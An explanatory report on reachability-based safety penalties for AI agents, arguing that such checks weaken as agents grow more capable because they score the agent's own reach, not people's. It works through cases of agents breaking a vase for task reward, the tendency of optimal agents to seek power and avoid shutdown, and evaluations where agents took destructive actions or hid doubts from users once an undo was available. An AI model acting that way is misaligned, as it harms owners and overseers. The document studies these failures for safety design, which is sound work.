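# Why reachability-based safety checks weaken as agents become more capable

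## What a reachability check measures and how capability enters it

A reachability check is a safety rule for AI agents that judges an action by what the agent could still bring about afterwards. In the simplest version, the agent may act if it could later return the world to the way it was. The rule appeals to designers because it needs no list of forbidden outcomes. The same check covers actions as different as smashing a vase and deleting the wrong files, because both are hard or impossible to undo. Researchers have proposed such checks for robots that learn by trial and error, for agents whose instructions leave out most of what people care about, and more recently for software agents.

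Reachability checks weaken as agents become more capable because they usually measure whether the agent itself can return to an earlier state, and a more capable agent has more ways to do so. It can therefore pass the check after a change that the people around it could not reverse by themselves. This can happen even when the agent truthfully reports what it can undo.

### States, policies and reachability

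Suppose a household robot has to carry a laundry basket across a living room, and a heavy cabinet blocks the shortest path. A *state* is a full description of the room at one moment, including the positions of the robot, the basket and the cabinet. An *action* is anything the robot can do in one time step, such as rolling forward or pushing. Doing nothing is also an action, called the *no-op*, and it has the same effect as switching the robot off for one step. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state. The *discount factor*, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later results count for less. A result worth 1 now is worth γ if it comes one step later and γ² if it comes two steps later.

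This last definition comes from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, a paper from the AI company DeepMind. The same paper defines the reachability of a state *y* from a state *x* as

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

Here $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that the policy π takes to get from *x* to *y*, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over chance events, and the maximum picks the policy with the best average. The score is 1 if the agent is already in state *y* and 0 if no policy ever gets there. Suppose the robot has pushed the cabinet into a corner and needs 20 steps to put everything back. With γ at 0.99, a value that Krakovna and colleagues used in their experiments, the reachability of the original room is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. If the attempt works only half the time and otherwise jams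 the cabinet for good, the score drops to 0.41. If γ is 1, delay doesn't lower the score, and the score is the best available probability of ever getting back.

The score depends on the agent's capability because the maximum is taken over the policies available to that agent. A robot that can push but not pull will never get the cabinet out of the corner, so the original room scores 0. The same room scores 0.82 for a robot with a gripper and 0.95 for a stronger one that needs only five steps. In all three cases, the cabinet is in the same corner and is equally heavy for the people who live there.

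Taken literally, the formula assumes an agent that acts as well as its body and surroundings allow, so practice alone would not change the score. But working versions have to estimate reachability. In the experiments of Krakovna and colleagues, the estimate initially treated each state as reachable only from itself, then added routes as the agent moved around and recorded which states led to which. Measured reachability can therefore grow either because the agent gets better equipment or because it learns more about what its equipment can do.

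### From reachability to a penalty

The most direct check based on this score is the *unreachability* penalty, 1 − R, where R is the reachability of some reference state from the current one. The three robots would receive penalties of 1, 0.18 and 0.05 for the same displaced cabinet. During training, the designer multiplies the penalty by a weight β and subtracts it from the task reward. This is more flexible than a strict ban on irreversible actions, which would stop an agent from making an omelette, however large the reward, because no policy can put broken eggs back together.

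Unreachability has a defect of its own. Once the reference state is out of reach, the penalty is at its maximum and further damage costs nothing, so breaking a hundred vases is no worse than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability* to fix this:

$$d_{RR}(s_t;s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\max\big(R(s'_t;s) - R(s_t;s),\,0\big)$$

The present state is $s_t$, the reference state is $s'_t$, and $S$ is the set of all states. For each state in $S$, the formula takes the reachability from the reference state and subtracts the reachability from the present state. It counts any gain as zero and averages the results over $S$. If a model of the living room distinguishes 100 states, and the cabinet in the corner lowers the reachability of 30 of them from 0.9 to 0, the penalty is 0.27. If the robot has a gripper and the reachability of those 30 states falls only to 0.75,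 the penalty is 0.045.

The reference state is called the *baseline*, and there are three common choices.

- **Starting state.** The baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. This gives the agent a reason to stop other people from changing anything, a fault known as *interference*. In one test world, an agent with this baseline took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt so that a hungry customer could not eat it.
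- **Inaction.** The baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had taken the no-op all along. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent leaves it alone. But an agent with a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt may collect the reward and then put the vase back to break, because the vase would have broken without it.
- **Stepwise inaction.** The baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had taken the no-op in place of its latest action only. This removes the motive for putting the vase back, but it also removes some good motives. As Krakovna explained on the podcast AXRP (2021), once a robot has opened the front door to go shopping, an open door becomes the default, and closing it incurs a penalty.

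The no-op is hard to define outside a toy world. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that an agent driving on a highway would probably crash if it did nothing. Much of the literature is about repairing baselines, but they matter less than one might expect to why these checks weaken as agents become more capable. A baseline determines which two states the formula compares, and the formula scores what the agent can reach from each.

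### Where the checks came from

The idea began with machines that could damage themselves while learning. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) observed that most methods for exploring unfamiliar environments assumed an agent could get from any state to any other. That assumption fails for a robot helicopter, which cannot recover on its own after a crash. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore allowed only policies under which the agent, if recalled at any moment, would have at least a user-chosen probability of returning to its home state.

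In one example, the result of the check depends on what the agent knows. Two maps of the environment are equally likely, and the agent cannot tell which is right. Both maps have a way home, but it starts with a different move on each. Moldovan and Abbeel count the trip as unsafe because the agent needs one return policy that works well enough given its uncertainty. An agent with better information could make the same trip and pass the check.

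*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) replaced the calculated return path with a learned one. Its agent trains two policies together, one to do the task and one to reset the environment afterwards. Before each step of the task, the reset policy's estimate of its own success has to clear a threshold; otherwise the agent starts resetting instead of taking the step. In a small gridworld, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of "hard" resets, which a person would have to carry out on a real robot, by 78 percent. As the set of states from which the agent could return grew during training, the check allowed the agent into more of the environment.

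For Eysenbach and colleagues, this growth was a benefit, because a robot that could undo the effects of its own actions could keep training without a person standing by. The stakes changed when researchers began to use similar measures to protect parts of the environment that the designer had forgotten to mention. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had suggested an "impact regularizer", a penalty on change to the environment, but warned that a simple version would make the agent resist changes from any source, including other people. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) then introduced a small test world in which the shortest route to a goal pushes a box into a corner, while a slightly longer route pushes it somewhere it can be moved back from. The paper suggested a penalty on irreversible actions as one approach.

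Relative reachability followed in 2018, and the box world shows why it was needed. Whichever way the agent pushes the box, the agent ends up on the far side and cannot restore the exact starting position. The unreachability penalty is therefore at its maximum on both routes. In tests by Krakovna and colleagues, this penalty failed with every baseline, while relative reachability scored close to the best possible with all of them. A related method, attainable utility preservation, measures the reward an agent could collect for various goals instead of the reachability of states.

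*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends attainable utility preservation by adjusting the weight on the penalty while the agent runs. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for robots that learn without resets, labels a state irreversible only when a systematic search in the simulator finds no way back. For a robot arm, that search includes testing whether a fallen object is still within the arm's workspace. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts software agents' actions into five classes by the means of recovery that someone has declared for each action.

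### Who does the undoing

Calling a change "reversible" leaves open who would reverse it. In the living room, the robot might pull the cabinet out of the corner by itself. The residents might tell the robot to pull it out, or steady one end while the robot lifts the other. Or they might move it themselves with the robot switched off.

A reachability check measures whether the agent could undo a change, and a change that passes is *reversible for the agent*. A change is *recoverable by people* only if they could restore an acceptable state with the agent switched off or refusing to help. If the residents need the robot's help to undo a change, the outcome also depends on whether the robot is still in the house, still works and does what they ask. The formula for R includes none of these conditions.

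Neither property implies the other. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar et al., 2022) studies robots that get stuck and have to call a person. Its standard case is an arm that has pushed an object off a table. The arm cannot reach the floor, so the change is irreversible for the arm, but a supervisor can pick the object up. A check on the arm's reach is too strict here but too lenient in the cabinet case, and cases like the cabinet become more common as robots get stronger.

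The word "acceptable" is needed because nobody ever restores a state exactly. Armstrong (2019), in *Reversible changes*, imagines a robot that kicks a bucket of water into a pool. If people care only about the quantity of water, the robot can undo the change by refilling the bucket. If someone had balanced the salts in the water for an industrial process, undoing the change takes a great deal of work. If it was the last bathwater of a husband who has since died, no one can undo it. Armstrong concludes that any useful measure of reversibility must include some information about human preferences. That problem is separate from the problem of whose abilities count, so solving it would not resolve the cabinet example.

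### The argument in steps

The case against relying on these checks for capable agents has five steps.

1. A reachability check measures what the agent can bring about.
2. What the agent can bring about grows with its capability.
3. The penalty for a given change therefore tends to shrink as the agent becomes more capable.
4. What people can bring about without the agent need not grow at the same time.
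5. So the check can pass a change that leaves people unable to restore what they had, or to manage without the agent.

Krakovna said on AXRP that relative reachability compares the options the agent has after acting with the options it would have had if it had done nothing. In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) criticized earlier work on side effects for considering only the agent's own future abilities, and argued that a safe agent should also consider the wellbeing and agency of others. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, call such measures "indexical", meaning that they score the world by what one particular agent can do in it.

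Reach grows with capability because the formula takes a maximum over policies, and adding policies cannot lower a maximum. Eysenbach and colleagues saw a learned version of the same growth in training. Naiff and Goel considered whether an agent could get around a penalty by building a helper. They concluded that a helper does not directly defeat a reachability measure but does let the agent gain power. Gaining power is enough to defeat the measure, because a powerful enough agent has so many actions available that it can change a great deal and still keep its ability to reach its goals.

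The third step describes only a tendency, because relative reachability subtracts one score from another and capability can raise both. A more capable agent can therefore face a higher penalty for some changes. Suppose a robot throws out a broken clock. The measure records a loss only if the robot could have repaired the clock, and the penalty shrinks again only if the robot is so skilled that it could build an equivalent clock from parts. Lindner and colleagues describe another way capability can raise the penalty. An agent that predicts the consequences of its actions in fine detail will find large differences from the baseline almost everywhere, and may end up doing nothing. The simple unreachability penalty does not rise with capability when the two states stay fixed and the agent only gains policies.

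Concern for people's own abilities is as old as side-effect penalties, but the formulas left it out. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, an early post on attainable utility, starts from the idea that bad impact is a "decrease in our ability to achieve our goals", where "our" refers to people. The resulting measure scores the agent's ability instead. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that people keep control only if they can interrupt an AI system while essential functions continue, with fallback arrangements that work when needed. A score for the system's own reach does not measure whether these conditions hold.

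None of these works combines all five steps. Naiff and Goel come closest, with the first three. They do not ask what people could restore for themselves, and the alternative they compare measures features of the world, such as air pressure or share prices, rather than human abilities. Krakovna came close to describing the practical danger. She said on AXRP that a false sense of security was a likely way for her own research to do harm, because designers might trust an impact measure that misses important cases and leave out other safeguards.

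The fourth step is the most open to dispute because it depends on facts about people and their tools. If the stronger robot comes with a trolley that the residents can use on their own, their reach grows along with the robot's, and the low penalty for moving the cabinet is appropriate.

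## A broken vase that a better agent can repair

In the standard toy example from research on side effects, an agent has to cross a room where a vase stands on the shortest path. It can either knock the vase over or take a little longer to walk around it. When Krakovna explained relative reachability on AXRP, she said that an agent that breaks the vase can no longer reach any state in which the vase is intact, and is penalized for that. The host, Daniel Filan, objected that people can fix vases, and asked whether the intact vase would still be reachable if the agent could mend it and put it back on the table.

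Krakovna replied that the answer depends on discounting. Without it (γ = 1), a vase that the agent can certainly repair counts as fully reachable, so there is no penalty for breaking it. Discounting lowers the reachability score for each step of the repair, which makes the intact vase slightly less reachable than if the agent had walked around it and gives the agent some reason to leave it alone.

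The strength of that reason depends on how quickly the agent can repair the vase. The calculation does not include the fact that most people cannot rebuild a smashed vase at all.

### Extra abilities never raise the unreachability penalty

Take two agents in the same room. One has a set of actions A, and the other has a larger set A′ that contains everything in A. Both have the same discount factor, and every action in A has the same effects whichever agent performs it. Then for any two states *x* and *y*,

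$$R_{A'}(x;y) \ge R_A(x;y)$$

To prove this, let π be the best policy that the agent with fewer actions has for getting from *x* to *y*. The other agent can also follow π, because π uses only actions in A. Those actions have the same effects for both agents, so the number of steps to *y* has the same probability distribution, and π has the same score, $R_A(x;y)$, for both. The other agent's best policy is at least as good as π, so its reachability is at least as high.

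The unreachability penalty is 1 − R, so for a given change it falls or stays the same when an agent gains actions.

The recursive formula in the paper by Krakovna and colleagues shows when the penalty actually falls. For two different states,

$$R(x;y) = \gamma \max_a \sum_z p(z \mid x,a)\, R(z;y)$$

where *p* is the probability that action *a* leads from *x* to *z*. A new action adds an entry to the list from which the maximum picks, and removes none. It matters only if, somewhere along the way, it offers a better route to *y* than the old actions did. Learning to whistle does nothing for the vase, but learning to use glue does.

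The result also covers improvements to skills the agent already has. If an agent's repairs used to work half the time and now work nine times out of ten, the better technique counts as a new action, and the agent can still use the old one.

The proof covers only upgrades that add actions without changing the effects of the old ones. It does not cover a stronger robot that is also heavier and cracks the floor tiles as it rolls. The proof also compares the same broken vase with the same intact vase, but a more capable agent may do other, larger damage. The proof does not guarantee that this damage will carry a smaller penalty.

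### Three agents and one task gain

Suppose knocking the vase over saves enough time to add 0.1 to the task reward, and walking around it brings no gain and no penalty. The discount factor is 0.99, the penalty weight β is 1, and the state records only the condition of the vase. The agent receives the penalty once, when the vase breaks, as it would with a stepwise inaction baseline.

| Fastest repair available to the agent | Reachability of the intact vase | Penalty | Task gain minus penalty |
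|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | −0.90 |
| 100 steps | 0.37 | 0.63 | −0.53 |
| 5 steps | 0.95 | 0.05 | +0.05 |

Breaking the vase leaves its owners with the same shards whichever of the three agents does it, but only the agent that can mend it in five steps comes out ahead. An agent that needed ten steps would also gain, because the penalty would be just under 0.1. At eleven steps the penalty would be just over 0.1, and the agent would do better to leave the vase intact.

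A designer could raise the weight β, but at 2 the five-step agent still breaks the vase, though barely, since its penalty is 0.098. A weight of 3 stops that agent, but one that needs only three steps to repair the vase has a penalty of 0.089 and still breaks it. For a given task gain, any fixed weight stops only agents whose repair time exceeds some limit, so a fast enough agent will still break the vase.

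On AXRP, Krakovna suggested choosing the weight by starting with a high value, at which the agent does nothing, and lowering it until the agent starts to act. Ideally, the agent does something useful before the weight is so low that it ignores side effects. She called the method ad hoc and said designers would probably do this in simulations close to the real setting. A weight chosen this way suits the agent it was tuned on. If a successor can repair things much faster, the same weight gives less protection, even if the room and the task haven't changed.

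Discounting keeps the penalty somewhat sensitive to the amount of damage. An agent that mends vases one at a time, at five steps each, needs 500 steps to restore a hundred, which gives a penalty of 0.99. It would have to learn to mend them all at once to reduce the penalty to 0.05.

Discounting also accounts only for how long a repair takes. Krakovna and colleagues point out that their measure leaves out the reward an agent loses in reaching a state, so a state one step away looks close even if that step loses a lot of reward. A repair that uses up the household's savings would score the same as a free one that took equally long. They suggest adding a term for lost reward, which would improve the vase calculation, but a more efficient agent would also lose less reward making the repair.

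### Being able to repair the vase and repairing it

The maximum in R is taken over everything the agent could do next, regardless of what it will actually do. The five-step agent therefore receives a penalty of 0.05 for breaking the vase, whether or not it then mends the vase.

Under the stepwise baseline, the agent has no reason to repair the vase. One step after the accident, the baseline already includes the broken vase, so leaving it broken adds no further penalty. Repairing it does add one. With a discount factor of 0.99, the reachability between two different states is never above 0.99, so every step that changes the vase, even to repair it, incurs a stepwise unreachability penalty of at least 0.01.

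The incentives are better when the baseline is the starting state, because the agent is penalized at every step until the vase is back to normal. If it starts the repair at once, the penalties are about 0.05, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, or 0.15 in total. If it leaves the vase broken for 20 steps, they total nearly 1. So the agent would repair a vase it had broken, but it wouldn't break one for a task gain of 0.1. An agent that needs only three steps for the repair would incur a total penalty of 0.06, so it would break the vase for that gain and then repair it. That is a much better result for the owners, although this baseline also gives the agent a motive to interfere with changes that other people make.

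There is a reasonable argument that a penalty of 0.05 is about right. *Avoiding Side Effects by Considering Future Tasks*, a later paper that Krakovna described on AXRP, says side effects matter because the agent may later receive other tasks in the same environment, such as putting flowers in the vase for a dinner party. If nobody will use the room again, a broken vase doesn't matter. On this view, a vase that takes five steps to mend delays the flowers by five steps, so the penalty should be small.

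The argument works if people will always rely on the agent for anything they want done with the vase. But someone who wants to arrange flowers herself while the agent is busy elsewhere can't use the vase, because it is still broken.

### Relative reachability can rise before it falls

Relative reachability, as the example of the broken clock showed, can move either way when an agent becomes more capable.

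There is still a ceiling on it. No reachability is above 1, so for each state *s* the loss in reachability is at most 1 − R(s_t;s), where *s_t* is the present state. Averaging over all states gives

$$d_{RR}(s_t;s'_t) \le \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\big(1 - R(s_t;s)\big)$$

The right-hand side is how far the agent falls short of being able to reach every state from its current one. By the earlier proof, this shortfall never grows when the agent gains actions. If the agent could reach every state immediately, the shortfall would be zero, and so would the penalty for any change. But the shortfall is only a ceiling, and below it the penalty can rise or fall as the agent gains actions.

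A model can show the shift by tracking only two states, the vase intact on the floor and the vase intact on the shelf. In the baseline state the vase is intact on the floor, and in the present state it is broken.

| Agent | Reachability of floor and shelf with the vase intact | Reachability of floor and shelf with the vase broken | Relative reachability penalty | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can neither carry nor repair | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
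| Can carry in 2 steps | 1 and 0.98 | 0 and 0 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Can carry in 2 steps and repair in 5 | 1 and 0.98 | 0.95 and 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

If an agent that can neither carry nor repair the vase breaks it, only the starting state becomes unreachable. If the agent can carry the vase, breaking it also makes the state with the vase on the shelf unreachable, and the penalty nearly doubles. Learning to repair the vase doesn't change what the agent can do with it intact, but it makes both states reachable again after a break, so the penalty drops to about a twentieth of its previous size.

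The penalties drop even when the agent is far from able to reach every state. An agent that can get back to the baseline state can continue from there to any state it could have reached before, so R(s_t;s) is at least R(s_t;s′_t) × R(s′_t;s). In a static room, the relative reachability penalty is therefore never larger than the unreachability penalty. A five-step repair keeps both at or below 0.05, whatever else the agent can or can't do.

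Krakovna and colleagues work through an example with two vases and an agent that can break them but not mend them. Breaking one vase gives a relative reachability penalty of about 0.50, and breaking both gives about 0.75. If the agent could mend each vase in five steps, the penalties would be about 0.02 and 0.04. Breaking two vases would still carry a larger penalty than breaking one, as relative reachability was meant to ensure, but a task gain of 0.1 would outweigh either penalty.

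### What counts as restored

By this argument, a capable enough agent could reverse almost anything. Whether that is true depends heavily on what counts as getting something back.

In Armstrong's example, a robot kicks a bucket of water into a pool. Whether the robot can undo this depends on its tools and on why the water mattered. A robot with a good chemistry kit could restore a particular balance of salts that a simpler robot could not, but no kit would help if the water came from a dead husband's last bath. Armstrong adds that, strictly speaking, nearly all actions are irreversible, and that people call some reversible because they don't care about the remaining difference.

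Armstrong rejects telling the robot to avoid the bucket in every case as a precaution, because almost any action could do irreparable harm by somebody's standards, and a robot that avoided all such actions would never move. The robot has to kick the bucket when nobody minds and there is something to gain, and both conditions depend on what people value.

Designers face the same choice when they decide what a state records. Filan pointed out on AXRP that nobody could return every air molecule to its old position. Krakovna said that the description should be as coarse as possible while still capturing the differences that people care about, such as whether a vase is red or green. Coarser descriptions make more things reachable, because the agent can reach a state through any of the arrangements that the description treats as the same. If the model records only "intact vase on the table", it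 treats a replacement from a shop the same as a repair. That description is too coarse if the owner values the vase because their grandmother made it, though it is adequate if they just keep umbrellas in it.

A variant in the paper by Krakovna and colleagues gives the agent partial credit for getting close, with a score of $e^{-\delta}$ for reaching a state at distance δ from the target. Ignoring delay, a glued vase at a distance of 0.1 from the original scores 0.90, and one at a distance of 3 scores 0.05. The formula doesn't specify which distance is right, and the two owners would choose differently.

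Krakovna answered Armstrong in the comments under his post. If the robot is on its way to put out a fire, she wrote, the designer can set a low weight on the whole penalty, so that the fire matters more than the bucket. If the water itself is precious, the designer can put more weight on the states that contain it. Some of the information needed to set these weights could come from how people have already arranged their surroundings. She thought an impact measure could use information about human preferences, as long as it needed less than learning human values in general would. Armstrong said that, in that case, they fully agreed.

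Weights determine how much each loss of reachability counts, but they can't add a penalty where the agent's reachability hasn't fallen. If the weights add up to 1, the relative reachability penalty is at most a weighted average of 1 − R, which still shrinks to zero as R approaches 1 for every state. Even if a designer gave the intact vase nearly all the weight, the five-step agent's penalty would be only about 0.05.

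Another commenter, Michael Cohen, came close to stating the problem while defending attainable utility preservation. He argued that, for most goals, spilling a special salt mixture lowers what the agent can attain by roughly the effort needed to make it again, so a mixture that is hard to make would receive more protection than an easy one. But the effort that matters is the agent's, and a capable robot might take a minute to prepare a mixture that would take the factory's staff a month.

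Donald Hobson tried to define restoration without referring to preferences. In his proposal, the robot has one hour to act and a second hour in which it could undo the action. The test compares the result with what would have happened had the robot done nothing. It uses only descriptions that help predict the near future, such as the energy in a system, and excludes those that don't, such as a code computed from the exact position of every dust speck. If slightly saltier water would later make a nuclear reactor explode, spilling the bucket would count as a large change, because the explosion would change many of the descriptions the test uses.

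Armstrong replied that this resembles entropy, and that people's ideas of "similar enough" don't follow it. Someone who needs any liquid would accept purple-tinted alcohol in place of the water, while the widow would accept no substitute. Hobson answered that he was relying on future consequences, with more energy meaning more significance, and not on human judgment. That deals with the reactor, but the bathwater has no such consequences. Hobson's test also still depends on the robot's capability, because an action passes if the robot could undo it in the second hour, and a better robot can undo more in an hour.

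### What no agent can restore

Some losses are permanent however capable the agent is. A person who has died cannot be brought back. If an agent reveals a secret, it may be able to delete every copy, but the people who read it will still know it. If a vase was needed for a dinner party, mending it the next day is too late. *Towards a New Impact Measure* adds that turning the planet into paperclips would take a while to undo, and that the free energy (the energy available for doing work) would never come back.

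*Revisable by Design* (2026), a paper on agents whose instructions change while they are working, has a class for actions with no possible compensation. It treats the resulting loss as a property of the available actions, so once the agent has acted, no algorithm can avoid the loss and only different tools can help. Better tools are a form of capability, so an action can leave this class as an agent becomes more capable. Smashing a vase belongs in the class for a robot without glue but not for one with glue, while killing someone belongs in it for both.

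Greater capability doesn't weaken reachability checks when a loss is permanent. The unreachability penalty stays at 1 however capable the agent becomes. The relative reachability penalty can even rise, as it did when the agent learned to carry the vase but not to repair it, because a more capable agent could have done more with what was lost.

This protection depends on how the state is described. Suppose a hospital's model records only whether each shift has a nurse. If a nurse dies, the agent can hire another, and the model shows a full recovery. Similarly, if a model lists files but not who has read them, a leak counts as undone once the agent deletes the copies.

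So the claim that almost everything becomes reversible is too strong. It is most plausible for objects, files and arrangements that people value for their use, because a good enough copy can replace them. These still make up much of what an agent might damage in a home or an office.

### Better foresight and real repairs

More capable agents are also better at recognizing harm before they cause it. *From Word to World* (2025) tested this in WebShop, a simulated online store where an agent cannot undo a purchase after checkout. Before checking out, each agent tried the step in a world model, a language model that predicts how the environment will respond, and went ahead only if the model predicted success. This raised every tested agent's success rate, and medium-capacity agents gained the most.

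Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, gave agents requests such as cancelling the flight reservation for Sophia Silva. The search showed one reservation but reported that two matched. Of 36 earlier agents, 23 acted on the visible record in more than half of their runs. The newest Claude and GPT models always opened the second record and then never acted. Raising the reasoning effort of one earlier model, gpt-oss-120b, increased the share of runs in which it opened the second record from under 10 percent to over 90 percent. At the higher effort, it acted in fewer than 5 percent of runs with two matches, but still acted in nearly every run with only one.

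But in another test, Zhao and colleagues gave 13 of the earlier agents a way to undo the action. Those that had held back became more willing to act, mostly without telling the user about the doubt. They were in a similar position to the agent that has learned to mend the vase. The newest models were not included in this test, so it is unclear whether they would react the same way.

Results from the AI company OpenAI are also mixed. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra was significantly less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to take potentially destructive actions such as losing data. It also reports 89 percent fewer unintended outcomes in one workplace evaluation. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from two months earlier, reports that Sol scored 0.83 for avoiding overwriting users' data, better than the smaller GPT-5.6 models Terra (0.81) and Luna (0.73) but worse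 than the older GPT-5.5 (0.88). OpenAI also changed Astra's training to improve its alignment, so its improvement over Sol can't be attributed to capability alone.

Foresight of this kind helps most with permanent harm. In the vase example, though, the five-step agent passes the safety check because it correctly predicts that it could mend the vase in five steps.

A capable agent can also help people by repairing the vase, even when somebody else broke it. The agent then has to know which earlier state people want back. OpenAI found that its Codex coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits a user had made while the models were working. When training GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI therefore simulated a user who made conflicting edits and rewarded the model for leaving them in place. Restoring the files to their earlier state would have erased the user's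 work.

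## An agent penalized for gaining power

Relative reachability penalizes an agent for the options it loses and ignores the options it gains. A capable agent passes the check because it can reach so much, so a natural fix is to penalize gains in reach as well. The agent would then be penalized for copying a master key, just as it is for breaking a vase. The main method that does this, attainable utility preservation (AUP), works well in small test worlds. But it still scores the agent's own abilities, and its original formula responds less and less to further gains as an agent nears the most it could ever attain.

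### Counting gains as well as losses

Suppose a household robot copies the key to a locked workshop, and in a model with 100 states this raises the reachability of 40 of them from 0 to 0.9. Relative reachability counts only losses, so the robot gets no penalty. If it counted the absolute value of each difference instead, the penalty would be 0.36, the average change over all 100 states. Krakovna and colleagues tested both versions, which they call truncated and absolute.

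They also point out that the absolute version can discourage the robot from making changes people want. If the robot brings home a trolley that the residents can also use, everyone's reach grows, and the robot incurs a penalty for its share of the improvement.

Penalizing gains in power does not raise the penalty for breaking a vase if the robot could already mend it on arrival, because the baseline includes that skill. If the repair takes five steps, breaking the vase lowers the reachability of the intact vase from 1 to 0.95, so the penalty is 0.05 whether or not gains are penalized. Acquiring the means of repair during the task may also go unpenalized. In a model that records only where the vase is and whether it is intact, a tube of glue makes no state easier to reach until the vase breaks. The robot can therefore fetch the glue without a penalty and then break the vase with a penalty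 of only 0.05.

A penalty on gains in power applies only to power that an agent acquires by acting, and only if the model represents it. Training that makes an agent more capable raises its baseline, so the penalty doesn't count that increase.

### The AUP formula

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replaced the reachability of states with the rewards an agent could collect for a set of *auxiliary goals*. These are reward functions that the agent doesn't pursue and that serve only to measure what it could do. The agent's reward for taking action *a* in state *s* becomes

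$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

- **R(s,a)** is the ordinary task reward.
- **Q_i(s,a)** is the attainable utility for auxiliary goal *i*: the most discounted reward the agent could collect for that goal if it took action *a* now and then pursued the goal as well as possible.
- **Q_i(s,∅)** is the same quantity if the agent takes the no-op now. The baseline is therefore stepwise inaction.
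- **The numerator** adds up the changes. The absolute value applies to each goal separately, so a gain for one goal can't cancel a loss for another.
- **The denominator** is the scaling term. It expresses the change as a share of what the agent could attain after doing nothing, so the units of the auxiliary rewards don't matter.
- **λ** is the weight on the penalty, like β in the earlier formulas.

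In an example with invented numbers, an agent has three auxiliary goals. After the no-op, it could collect rewards of 10, 20 and 10. After copying the workshop key, it could collect 8, 26 and 10, because copying takes time away from the first goal but the workshop helps with the second. The absolute changes add up to 8 and the scaling term is 40, so the ratio is 0.2. A truncated version would count only the loss of 2 and give 0.05.

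Turner and colleagues hoped that an agent that stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals will also stay able to pursue the right one, even if nobody has specified it. They tested this in five small gridworlds, usually with 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals, although five were enough. An AUP agent that planned ahead achieved the best outcome in all five worlds, and relative reachability did so in three. One of relative reachability's two failures came from its inaction baseline. The other was in a world with an off switch, where staying on counts as a gain. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it also used stepwise inaction and absolute differences, so the random goals probably don't explain AUP's better results.

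On AXRP, Daniel Filan asked Turner why the method measures the robot's abilities, since the trouble with a robot breaking a vase seems to be that the owner can no longer use the vase. Turner answered that the choice was largely for convenience, because a designer knows which actions the robot can take, while a person's are hard to list or measure. Turner also justified the choice by arguing that there is a limit to how much people can lose if they can still correct the robot and it can still do the right thing.

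Both conditions matter. Filan observed later in the interview that preserving the robot's abilities comes close to preserving people's only if people mainly get things done through the robot. Turner agreed, and said the method implicitly relies on people being able to correct the agent. In this report's terms, the justification covers changes that are reversible for the agent while it cooperates, but does not show that they are recoverable by people.

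### From side effects to power

In 2020, Turner proposed a version of AUP for agents far more intelligent than people. It rests on Turner's *catastrophic convergence conjecture*, which is that goals not aligned with human interests tend to lead to catastrophe because the best way to pursue them involves seeking power. If that is true, an agent with no motive to gain power has no motive to cause a catastrophe, and designers could prevent catastrophes without describing human values.

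Turner explained the appeal of this idea on AXRP. Under Goodhart's law, a stand-in for a real aim becomes unreliable once someone optimizes it hard. That explains why an agent with a slightly wrong goal would do somewhat badly, but not why everyone would die. Turner thought power-seeking was a large part of the answer, because a power-seeking agent would take control of the future away from people.

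The same work led to a set of theorems about power. Turner told Filan that they began as an attempt to understand why preserving random goals prevented side effects at all. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral dissertation, presents AUP and the theorems together. The theorems define the power of a state as

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big]$$

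$V^*_R(s)$ is the largest total discounted reward an agent could collect from state *s* under the reward function *R*, and the average is over a range of reward functions. The formula subtracts the reward for the present state because the agent can no longer influence it. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose an agent can go left, which leads only to state A, or right, which leads to a choice between B and C. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to these states, and in four of them the best state is on the right. If all six are equally likely, an agent that knows its goal and pursues it perfectly is more likely to go right. The theorems extend this result to any two sets of options where one contains a relabeled copy of the other. Shutdown usually appears in such models as a single state with no exit, so the best policy avoids it under most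 reward functions.

Optimal agents tend to gather power, but they do not always gather as much as they can. On AXRP, Turner gave the example of an agent that can teleport to every place on Earth except one. It could spend a step upgrading its device to reach the last place, but for most destinations it does better to teleport immediately.

### Does relative reachability favor power-seeking?

Reachability is closely related to power. If each auxiliary goal is to reach one particular state once, the attainable utility for that goal is the reachability of that state. Average reachability is therefore a rough measure of the agent's power. The relative reachability penalty can be at most 1 minus this average, so an agent with a lot of power in this sense can never incur a large penalty.

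A listener to Krakovna's interview wondered whether the check might even encourage power-seeking. If two actions serve the task equally well and one closes off fewer options, the theorems suggest that most agents would prefer that one anyway, and relative reachability gives them another reason to.

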